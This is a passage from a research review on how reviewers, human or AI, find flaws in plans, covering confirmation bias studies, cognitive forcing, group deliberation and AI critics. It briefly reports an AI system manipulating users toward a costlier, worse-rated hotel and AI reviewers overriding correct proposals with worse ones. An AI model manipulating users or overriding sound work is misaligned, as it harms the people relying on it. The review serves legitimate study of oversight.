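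The set 1 2 5 shows her that her guess about DAX was too narrow. People seldom try such a set in the ordinary task, where it would be a negative test of their only hypothesis. With a second rule to find, it is also a positive test of her guess about MED, and people readily make positive tests. The second rule therefore lets this ordinary habit produce falsifying tests, even if she never wants to prove herself wrong.

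Branchini and colleagues call adding a second rule the most successful change to Wason's task in the literature, and at least three teams have found a benefit. Later experiments by Gale and Ball show that the benefit depends on which example of the second rule people see. They gave people 2 4 6 as an example of one rule, called DAX, and varied the example of the other, called MED. About 75% solved the task when the MED example was 6 4 2, about 34% when it was 9 8 1, and only about 20% when it was 4 4 4, which is no better than people usually do at their first attempt with a single rule. 6 4 2 differs from 2 4 6 only in direction, which is the feature that matters. 9 8 1 also has uneven gaps and odd numbers, and 4 4 4 draws attention to whether the numbers are equal.

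Gale and Ball could choose 6 4 2 because they knew the answer. A company doesn't know which file its next deletion plan will wrongly remove, but it may know about earlier mistakes. It could ask the reviewer to list both files that are safe to delete and files the company must keep, and show her an example of the second kind, such as an old log that a colleague once needed. She would then look for more files like that log, which is easier than looking for a reason to reject the plan. But reviewing a deletion plan is very different from solving a number puzzle, and a badly chosen example might help as little as 4 4 4 did.

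### Thinking in opposites

Branchini and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without hinting at the number rule, so their training used shapes, such as figures with straight or curved sides. They divided 180 volunteers from psychology classes into three equal groups. One group learned to pick a property of the example, write down its opposite and test a set that had the opposite. Another learned to list properties in the same way but test sets that had them. The third had no training. Everyone then had three chances to announce the rule.

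In the opposites group, 78% found it, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without training. The advantage appeared at the first announcement.

To apply the method to 2 4 6, the student starts with the fact that the numbers are even and tries odd ones, such as 1 3 5. The answer is "yes", so the numbers don't have to be even. The gaps are also equal, so she tries 2 4 10. The answer is "yes" again, so the gaps don't have to be equal. Finally, the numbers go up, so she tries 6 4 2. The answer is "no", so direction matters.

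The participants didn't need more tests to do this. The untrained group tried more sets before each announcement than either trained group, but kept returning to the same idea. People in the opposites group tried descending sets more often and sooner. They were not reliably more likely to try uneven gaps, even though an increasing set with uneven gaps is what rules out "up in twos". The prompt seems to have helped mainly by making people notice direction, which they often overlook because it appears together with the regular gaps.

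A 2023 experiment by the same team also found a benefit, but it lacked a group that only listed properties, so careful attention to the example might have explained the gain. The newer experiment rules out that explanation. The evidence still comes from one team and one puzzle, and people took longer to reach the answer. The task also can't show whether the method would make someone reject a sound plan, because nearly everyone's first guess about 2 4 6 is wrong, so doubting it almost always helps.

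For the disk-space plan, the result depends on which properties the reviewer writes down. She might write that the files are logs, are older than ninety days and take up space. The opposites are other kinds of file, newer files and small files, and considering these wouldn't lead her to the fraud investigator. If she also writes "nobody needs these files", the opposite is "somebody needs one of them", and she would know to look for that person. But the plan doesn't mention that assumption, so she would have to think of it before the method could help.

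### Considering the opposite

In social psychology, *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a similar instruction against people's habit of judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Asking the students to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not stop them from favouring the study that agreed with them. The bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study in the same way if its results had gone the other way. This is evidence against explaining the bias by motivation alone, since asking students to be fair did little without a specific way to do it.

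Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that car experts were less influenced by a suggested price when they had to name reasons against it. But asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more predictable than people who had to list two, apparently because they struggled and took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. A form that requires ten objections to a plan might therefore leave a reviewer more confident in it than a form that requires two. None of these experiments asked people to approve or reject a plan, so they provide little evidence about hit rates and false alarms in review.

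### Drawing paths before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, required people to produce an actual counterexample. An earlier study by Siu, a member of the team, had found that people often miss the losing routes that a robot constraint allows. In the 2024 study, 55 adults each judged whether ten constraints were valid. A constraint was valid if any robot obeying it would win, which meant reaching its goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Participants earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

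Two of the three groups had to draw paths on the grid first. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the constraint and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the constraint. The controls simply answered. (Four more people thought aloud while working, and their scores are not in the table.)

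| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paths | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Paths, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Paths, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether checked paths help or hurt accuracy. Judging from the published averages and spreads, they could plausibly have lowered it by as much as 6 percentage points or raised it by as much as 16. Hurley and colleagues also excluded the eight people who gave up. They identified most of these people by how little time they had spent, and the time limits differed between groups. Half of the eight were controls, so the exclusions may have slightly skewed the comparison.

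At face value, checked paths added half a correct answer out of ten but took an extra 20 minutes. That gain could justify the time for a constraint on a dangerous machine, but not for most everyday approvals.

The rules of the exercise may have worked against it. Suppose a bad constraint allows ten routes, of which nine win and one loses. If a reviewer picked three times at random, she would draw three winning routes 73% of the time, so three wins should raise her belief that the constraint is valid only from 50% to 58%. But she isn't picking at random, because she has to find winning routes to answer "valid". She learns nothing about the tenth route from three wins she went looking for, though they may feel like evidence.

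The paths people drew fit this account. When a constraint was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it. Someone could find three legitimate winning routes and wrongly approve the constraint. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing paths may focus people too closely on one part of what the constraint allows.

Another reason for the pattern is that 34% of the paths in the group without software checks broke the constraint. A person who drew a forbidden losing path would have correctly answered "invalid", but for a bad reason. A company that counted only rejections would credit her with finding a flaw she had not found. It could catch this error by requiring her to submit the counterexample and then checking it.

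In the newer study, a constraint's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly, so the study did not detect the affirmation bias found in 2023. The change can't be attributed to drawing paths, because the analysis combined all three groups. The newer study had fewer participants, fewer constraints per person, and two possible answers instead of three, and any of these differences might explain the change.

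The study also tested the demand for counterexamples unevenly, because participants who wanted to approve a constraint never had to attempt a losing path. One did anyway, imagining that the robot was trying to get itself caught and asking whether the constraint would let it. A fairer test would have everyone spend a few minutes attempting a losing path before approving. Feedback seems worth keeping. Of the 14 people who described the task as confusing or frustrating, eight were in the group that drew paths without feedback, and only one was in the group whose paths the software checked.

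### Questions about an AI system's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to a reviewer's ordinary work. They recruited 214 people online in Britain and the United States and showed them GPT-4o's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts that followed from them. Three plans had planted flaws. The plan for analysing product reviews contained a wrong step, the one for tidying up meeting minutes left out an essential step, and the one for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. Participants judged how ready each plan and draft was, answered any questions assigned to their group, then judged it again and wrote feedback, which could earn a bonus if it was good.

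One group answered questions about assumptions. They chose a step of the plan and said what the AI system must have assumed, in their own words or by picking from options GPT-4o had written. A second group answered what-if questions, choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

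People accepted flawed work least often after the assumption questions and most often after the what-if questions, a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). The effect size (Cramér's V = 0.19) implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points unless overreliance was very rare or nearly universal. Neither kind of question differed significantly from having no questions. These tests therefore don't fully support the abstract's wording that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", because the significant difference is from the what-if group, which did worst. The tests also treat each person's several answers as if they came from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

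Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers and for differences between people and tasks. Its estimates run in the opposite direction from the simple comparison. The table shows the model's estimates beside the order of the groups in that comparison.

| Questions | People | Accuracy in the simple comparison | Adjusted accuracy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
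| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | 33% |
| Assumptions and what-if | 59 | Second | 42% |
| None | 60 | Third | 52% |
| What-if | 50 | Lowest | 58% |

The two analyses give opposite orders, yet the paper describes them as consistent. On a literal reading of the model, asking about assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct judgement compared with asking nothing (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002).

A likely explanation is that the statistical model predicts mistakes, which the paper mislabels as correct answers. Other results also look reversed. People did worse on the flawed plans in the simple comparison but better on them in the model, and the model associates open-minded thinking with lower accuracy. If the labels are reversed, adjusted accuracy was 67% with assumption questions and 48% with no questions, which would be a large benefit. But the paper also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same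 comparison after correcting for multiple tests, and the correction should not have raised it that far from 0.002. Until the team clarifies the coding, the experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than asking what-if questions, but leaves open whether either is better than a "Proceed" button.

People who answered no questions wrongly rejected sound work most often, and people who answered assumption questions did so least often, though these differences were not significant. So there is no sign that the assumption questions simply made people more suspicious. The assumption questions also did not detectably add to the workload.

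The assumption questions helped more than the what-if questions, which suggests that reviewers needed help finding flaws as well as a reason to look. Someone who finds it hard to see what a plan takes for granted can still recognise a plausible answer in the list that an assumption question provides. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin, then noticed that a step seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. The what-if questions start from the plan's existing steps, so they help less with a missing step, and they leave people to work out the consequences themselves. One interviewee said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

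A list of assumptions leaves out any that its author didn't notice. To expose the flaw in the disk-space plan, the list would have to include "nobody will need a log once it is ninety days old". An AI system that had noticed this assumption might have written a better plan, so the system that wrote this one might also leave the assumption off its list.

### Making people stop before they accept

Ghosh and colleagues regard their questions as a kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think about an AI system's output before they go on. The idea came from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses and requirements to rule out another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the standard study of cognitive forcing in work with AI systems. It tested three designs. In one, people had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion; in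 another, they had to click a button to see it; and in the third, they had to decide for themselves first. None of the designs required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the study as having done so.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient.

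When the system was wrong, people removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time if they had a forcing step. Overreliance on the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, not a significant change. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably.

Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the meals on which the system was right, but we can estimate it from the other figures because those meals made up three quarters of the total.

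| Right ingredient removed | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| System right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the system was wrong and seem to have lowered it by about 5 points when the system was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The calculated drop could be partly noise, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also say the forcing steps reduced reliance on correct suggestions. When the system was wrong, people who had a forcing step still did much worse than people who saw no suggestion.

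In 1,000 suggestions from this system, forcing would lead people to correct about 48 more of the 250 wrong ones and spoil about 38 of the 750 right ones. If a better system were wrong only 5% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would correct nine or ten more mistakes and spoil nearly 50 good suggestions. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if a missed mistake did at least five times as much harm as a spoiled suggestion. That may well be the case when the system suggests a dangerous command, but not when it suggests a side dish.

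A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 suggestions adds more than eight hours, or about ten minutes for each extra mistake corrected at the original error rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat forcing as a way of changing how much effort it takes people to think. On that view, the problem with a fixed delay is that it adds the same burden to a sound suggestion as to a bad one. People also rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex, and they tended to like and trust a system less when they did better on the cases it got wrong.

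The benefit also depended on whether people said they enjoy demanding thought. Among those who did, fully correct decisions when the system was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. A company that adds a forcing step may therefore see the least improvement in reviewers who don't enjoy demanding thought, the ones it most wants to change.

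### Whether forcing works elsewhere

Later experiments have not repeated the original result cleanly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult questions from an American law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of jellybeans. Everyone had to answer alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers made good or bad equally often, so even the control group had one of the forcing steps that Buçinca and colleagues had tested. Even so, their accuracy on the law school questions rose only from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had it.

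Some participants also got a reminder to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got an argument that left them to work out the answer. On the law school questions, only the reminder made people significantly better at deciding when to follow GPT-4o. None of the three significantly improved final accuracy on either task. On the picture task, the reminder and the argument without a stated answer made people give less weight to the advice without improving their estimates, which resembles a reviewer becoming more suspicious of everything.

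The evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist helped medical students diagnose written cases, and mental health professionals who had learned about common errors made fewer of them in a randomised trial on childhood bipolar disorder. But Sherbino found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their mistakes on computer-based cases. The successes also don't transfer directly to an approval screen, because training someone to stop and think is different from building an interface that makes her do it. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can make people defer to AI more, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts. A reviewer who has to fill in the same box 50 times a day might tire of it quickly too.

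*AI Watchdog* (2026) directly tested the effect of requiring people to respond in writing. 150 people chatted with an AI system that sometimes tried to steer them, for example towards a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. In two of the five groups, a second AI system read the conversation and warned people when it detected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

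People who got no help followed 72% of the recommendations meant to steer them. A warning they could dismiss lowered this significantly, to 54%. People whose warning required a written reply followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise, and both followed about 60%. Writing had no detectable effect in either comparison, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. It also didn't measure whether people followed good advice, which the warnings may have discouraged too.

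Very few participants reported the manipulation when they had the chance, and 80% never flagged a message. The dismissible warning from the second AI system changed what participants chose, but it didn't make them noticeably better at spotting the manipulation themselves. They didn't have to think of an objection because the warning had already given them one.

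## Do second reviewers, human or AI, find what the first one missed?

If a reviewer can't think of an objection to the disk-space plan, a colleague or another AI system might. How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether they miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose Ana and Ben each reject 40% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, and the company sends back any plan that either of them rejects. If their mistakes are unrelated, Ben catches 40% of the flawed plans that Ana missed, so together they stop 64%. They also send back 19% of the sound plans. But if Ana mainly misses flaws that are hard for everyone to find, and Ben catches only 10% of the flawed plans she missed, together they stop 46%.

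A different kind of reviewer may miss different things. In Anthropic's study with planted commands, the classifier blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that testers had approved, almost the same as its overall rate of 89%.

### Groups on the selection task

The argumentative theory predicts that people find more mistakes in each other's reasoning than in their own. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the selection task. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) reports that about 9% of people solve the task alone. By contrast, 75% of the groups that Moshman and Geil tested in 1998 solved it.

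The simplest explanation, which psychologists call "truth wins", is that one member works out the answer and convinces the others. That member must be able to show that the answer is right, for example by pointing out that a 4 with an A behind it would break the rule. But this can't be the whole explanation. If 9% of people can solve the task, even a group of six has only a 43% chance of including one of them, and some groups in the 1998 experiment found the answer although none of their members had been right alone.

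Two studies have since found the benefit in Japan: *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust* (Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues, 2016) and *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (Boku, Yama and Mercier, 2018). Mercier and Yama worked on both.

In *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) repeated the experiment online on a much larger scale, collecting 500 discussions, nearly all of them between paid strangers using text chat. Each person chose cards alone, talked for a few minutes in a group of about three, and then chose again. Correct answers rose from 11% to 33%. Among 53 volunteers from a psychology department, they rose from 19% to 57%. In 43.8% of the groups that reached the right answer, no member had found it alone.

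Everyone who chose twice in this study had a discussion in between, so part of the gain may come from simply trying again. That part is probably small, because few people in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment changed their answers when they reconsidered alone.

The online groups did much worse than the 1998 groups, perhaps because many people hardly took part. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 of the online groups and found that about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. In 24 groups, everyone's last recorded answer was the same, and in 13 of those it was wrong. Unanimous approval can therefore be weak evidence that a plan is sound, even after discussion.

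People may not need to argue to get the benefit of working in a group. In the experiments in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, people who competed in auctions instead of discussing the selection task learned about as much about it as people in ordinary groups did. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback on payoffs. Two colleagues reviewing a plan can pool what they know, but they usually get no feedback until someone has carried it out.

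### Groups and believable conclusions

Groups may find it harder to expose a flawed argument when its conclusion is believable. Massolo and Traversi had 115 psychology students in Argentina judge eight syllogisms alone, then again in groups of four or five that had to agree. Another 111 students did the same with arguments about abortion, where "believable" meant that the conclusion matched the student's own position. The table shows how often people rejected each kind of argument.

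| Argument | Factual topics, alone → in groups | Abortion, alone → in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, believable conclusion | 51% → 44% | 62% → 75% |
| Flawed, unbelievable conclusion | 88% → 83% | 77% → 65% |
| Sound, believable conclusion | 17% → 2% | 34% → 8% |
| Sound, unbelievable conclusion | 37% → 12% | 35% → 25% |

Discussion made people better judges of arguments overall, but only because groups wrongly rejected far fewer sound ones. The average false-alarm rate fell from 27% to 7% on factual topics and roughly halved on abortion. Groups did not catch more flaws. Their average hit rate fell from about 70% to 64% on factual topics and stayed at about 70% on abortion.

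A flawed plan that looks plausible is most like a flawed argument with a believable conclusion. On factual topics, groups caught slightly fewer of these arguments than individuals did, though the difference could be due to chance. When only one member had judged an argument correctly on their own, the group got it right just 27% of the time.

On abortion, groups did catch more of the flawed arguments for conclusions most students liked. Massolo and Traversi suggest that some members disliked those conclusions and looked for ways to refute them. But about 92% of the students were on the same side of the debate, and two-thirds of the groups had no member on the other side. The suggestion also doesn't explain why groups got worse at rejecting flawed arguments for conclusions they disliked.

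### Appointed critics and real dissenters

If nobody opposes a plan, a company could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against it, whatever she really thinks. In 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared devil's advocates with people who really held a minority view, and found that the real dissenters led others to produce more and better ideas. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied groups of managers and other employees, and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the choice they already preferred.

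These experiments measured ideas and searches for information, so they don't show how many flaws either kind of critic would find in a plan. They do suggest that a reason to object isn't enough, since the role gives a devil's advocate one. A real dissenter often knows something the others don't. The fraud investigator knows which log files he is using, so the reviewer would do better to ask him than to have a colleague play his part.

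### Critiques written by AI systems

AI systems can criticise a plan at almost no cost. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did similar work on computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that critiques help people, but adds that AI critics can report problems that don't exist. In the 2024 study, people working with the AI critic reported fewer of these false problems than the critic alone, and caught about as many real ones.

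*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a better idea of how often AI critics are wrong. In the study, 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time, and those from three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. An author would have to discard roughly one in six of the AI criticisms, compared with one in 13 of those from the top-rated humans. But the AI reviewers also raised more significant issues, so their reviews could still be worth reading.

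Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. The adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and more complex. The low adoption rate for AI suggestions could mean that they were wrong or trivial, or that programmers ignored good ones because they came from an AI. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study by Cihan and colleagues in which programmers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but took longer to finish each review. Someone can resolve a comment without changing anything important, so this figure doesn't show that most of the comments were useful.

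AI help can also slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI system turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw more of these fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the original code. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the fixes from reviewers by default and showed them only to code authors.

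The form of the help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI system was unsure of its verdict. Showing people the evidence and search results without the verdict was the only method that helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, which is no reliable difference. An AI critic of the disk-space plan might likewise help the reviewer more by showing her who had recently opened the old files than by telling her that the plan is unsafe.

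Another approach is to help people compare many outputs at once. In a controlled study, people found more faulty AI-written explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool for judging such explanations, than with a simpler tool.

### Do ready-made comments hide other flaws?

If people check what a text mentions, a list of criticisms should draw their attention to the listed flaws and away from others. Tufano and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 29 experts who reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. Those who started from the AI review focused on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems than people working without it, but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

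*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny study in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers, who had worked independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A study of one paper and four people proves very little, but the narrow range is what we would expect if the critique had anchored their judgement. If so, four reviewers at a company who share an AI critique would provide less of a check than four who don't.

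Programmers often describe the opposite effect. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some said AI review cleared away small defects and left them free to think about larger questions. It also made criticism easier to deliver, since a reviewer could tell the author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code". These are people's impressions of their own work. Tufano and colleagues recorded their experts' work, and those experts did not find more serious problems. Reviewers could protect themselves by writing down their own objections before opening the AI critique, though this takes time and some will have nothing to write.

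### Do AI critics look for counterexamples?

An AI critic that looks for evidence in a plan's favour would repeat the reviewer's mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models try to work out hidden number rules, and all of them favoured testing sets of numbers that fitted their current guess. (Three models count twice because they were run with and without step-by-step reasoning.) The researchers then tried prompts based on two methods that had helped people with the 2-4-6 task: thinking in opposites, and looking for two rules, called DAX and MED.

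| Models | Rules found with no special prompt | With opposites | With two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those six | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| Five without step-by-step reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The average rise from 42% to 56% in the paper's abstract covers only the six models with step-by-step reasoning. Asking the other models for two rules made them worse on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain was four more games out of 80, which could be chance.

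Step-by-step reasoning alone did not make the models try to refute their guesses. Qwen3-14B found more rules when it reasoned step by step (34% compared with 23%), but for every 100 sets it tried that fitted its guess, it tried only 19 that did not, compared with 72 without the reasoning.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on transcripts produced with the opposites prompt, and the habit partly carried over to other tasks. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, solved 33% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition before the training and 60% after it. It had up to six attempts at each problem, and the researchers told it whenever an answer was wrong, which is feedback that a critic of a plan doesn't get.

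Results on the selection task are more encouraging for some kinds of review. In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 80 deontic rules, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and 80 arbitrary rules about subjects such as letters and numbers. Three of the four reasoning models got between 97.5% and 100% of the deontic rules right, but only 52.5% to 70% of the arbitrary ones. Like people, they were much better at looking for violations of a norm than at testing whether an arbitrary claim was true.

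Abe and colleagues also varied the negatives in the rules and concluded that the models' errors looked more like matching bias than confirmation bias. For example, with deontic rules, the fourth reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, chose the not-q card 92.5% of the time when the rule mentioned what was on it, and 47.5% of the time when it didn't. The people tested by Stahl and colleagues showed a similar drop, from 53% to 26%. But the three strongest models chose the not-q card every time with deontic rules, whatever the wording. With arbitrary rules, when the reasoning models chose unnecessary cards, they tended to choose ones the rule didn't mention, the reverse of matching.

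All the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how well an AI critic would do today.

### Agreement among AI reviewers

It is easy to have several AI systems review the same plan, but their agreement may be weak evidence that the plan is sound. Shao simulated the 100 online groups using a newer model from DeepSeek. Each simulated participant was given the answer that a real member had held before the group's discussion, and the participants then discussed the selection task. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated versions of those groups reached full agreement 85% of the time in the model's chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode.

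On the familiar task with letters and numbers, 84% of all reasoning-mode groups agreed on the right answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. Only 25% of groups agreed on the right answer in this version, and 74% agreed on a wrong one. The new rule was less natural, which may have made the task harder, but the simulated participants still agreed with each other in nearly every group.

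Keeping AI reviewers apart may not solve the problem. When Shao hid the participants' messages from one another, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, but in reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%. Copies of one model can make the same mistake without consulting each other. If a company asks five copies to review the disk-space plan and all five overlook the investigator, the five reviews are no more useful than one.

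Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, describe a programming example in which a model translated the same request into formal logic 30 times. Eight of the translations shared one mistake and only five were right, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. They instead have the model write the specification separately in two notations, designed to express the same idea with differently shaped formulas. A program then accepts the specification only if it can prove that the two versions mean the same thing.

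On two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed every intended result also rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best rival method. Two versions of a specification can still share a mistake, particularly if the request itself is wrong. For example, if someone mistakenly asks to delete every log older than ninety days, both versions will specify that deletion.

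### Making critics prove their objections

AI critics can also do harm by objecting to sound work. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small language models review proposals in 96 policy problems. Each problem had seven options, and the correct one was the best that did not violate a protected limit. When the reviewer's recommendation took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

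Ali then let the reviewer overrule a proposal only by identifying a violation of the limit and offering a replacement that respected it, both of which a program could check. This rule protected every correct proposal, and when a proposal broke the limit, the reviewers still found the best option as often as before. However, a reviewer could no longer improve a proposal that broke no limit but wasn't the best available. In a second set of problems, about choosing public projects, the rule lowered the share of correct final choices for such proposals by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

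Simply allowing the reviewer to leave a proposal alone was less reliable. In a further test with that option, one model kept all 48 correct proposals, while the other replaced all 48. Both models are small, and stronger ones might interfere less.

A human reviewer could apply the same standard to an AI critic. She can't tell whether the critic has found anything if it writes only that the disk-space plan "may delete important data", but she can check the claim in a minute if it names a ninety-one-day-old file that the fraud team opened yesterday. This would reduce false alarms, but she would also lose some good objections that nobody can prove before the plan goes ahead.

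### Counterexamples written by machine

An AI system could supply concrete cases and let the reviewer decide how a plan should handle them, instead of criticising the plan. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could write such cases for rules in Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system relate. One rule was that only students can be enrolled in courses. Many people wrote this in Alloy as "no professor is enrolled in a course", forgetting that a professor can also be a student.

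| Case | What the rule requires | What the mistaken version does |
|---|---|---|
| A student is enrolled | Allow | Allows |
| A professor who is not a student is enrolled | Forbid | Forbids |
| A professor who is also a student is enrolled | Allow | Forbids |

The mistake shows up only in the case of the professor who is also a student, not in the two obvious cases. GPT-5 wrote cases that a rule should allow and cases that it should forbid, and the researchers ran these against thousands of wrong specifications, mostly written by students. With one case of each kind, an average of 38% of each rule's wrong specifications went undetected. This fell to 10% with three of each kind and 6.4% with five.

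These figures somewhat overstate how well this would work in practice. The researchers had correct specifications to check GPT-5's cases against, and counted only the rules for which all its cases were valid. With five cases of each kind, that was 35 of the 43 rules. A company reviewing a new constraint has no correct version to check against, so a person would have to judge whether each case is right.

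It is also unclear how much such cases would help that person. Cunha and Macedo ran them automatically and did not test whether seeing them improved people's decisions, and no experiment seems to have compared reviewers with and without machine-written cases. If the main difficulty is imagining a counterexample, the cases should help a lot, because a reviewer who reads "a fraud investigator needs a ninety-one-day-old log" no longer has to think of that situation herself. But cases that the plan handles well could reassure her too much. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students approved many wrong programs after running tests that those programs could pass.

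GPT-5 also made some of the same mistakes as the people it was meant to help. Under one rule, a professor cannot teach colleagues. Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, when it meant only those who teach a course together. GPT-5 misread the word the same way in all three runs the researchers examined, and this rule accounted for nine of its 30 invalid cases.

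## Procedures for finding flaws in software, intelligence analysis and project planning

Programmers, intelligence analysts and project managers had to find flaws in plausible work long before AI systems produced any, and they have developed procedures for it. Researchers have tested several of these procedures on professionals. The tests are closer to a reviewer's job than card puzzles are, but most use short documents, and no participant suffers if a flaw is missed.

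### Tests that a program should pass

A software tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with a specification, which describes what the program should do. If the specification says that a phone number field accepts digits, she can run a positive test by entering digits and checking whether the field accepts them. She could also try letters, or the plus sign that begins an international number, even if the specification mentions neither.

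*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments with people of varying expertise. Participants tended to run only positive tests, which check what the specification says the software should do. More expertise and fuller specifications reduced this habit only partly. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues) reports about four positive tests for every test that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one, and still favoured positive tests.

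In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman had testers think aloud and concluded that the specification drives the hypotheses people test. This seems to fit the attentional view. They recommended complete specifications. If the specification says how the program must handle letters as input, testers don't have to think of that case themselves. But whoever writes the specification then has to think of the awkward inputs instead.

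Positive tests can find faults too, since a program may fail to do what it promises. But in a 2013 experiment in industry, Causevic and colleagues found that negative tests were more likely to expose defects. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the field, cites research linking confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished software.

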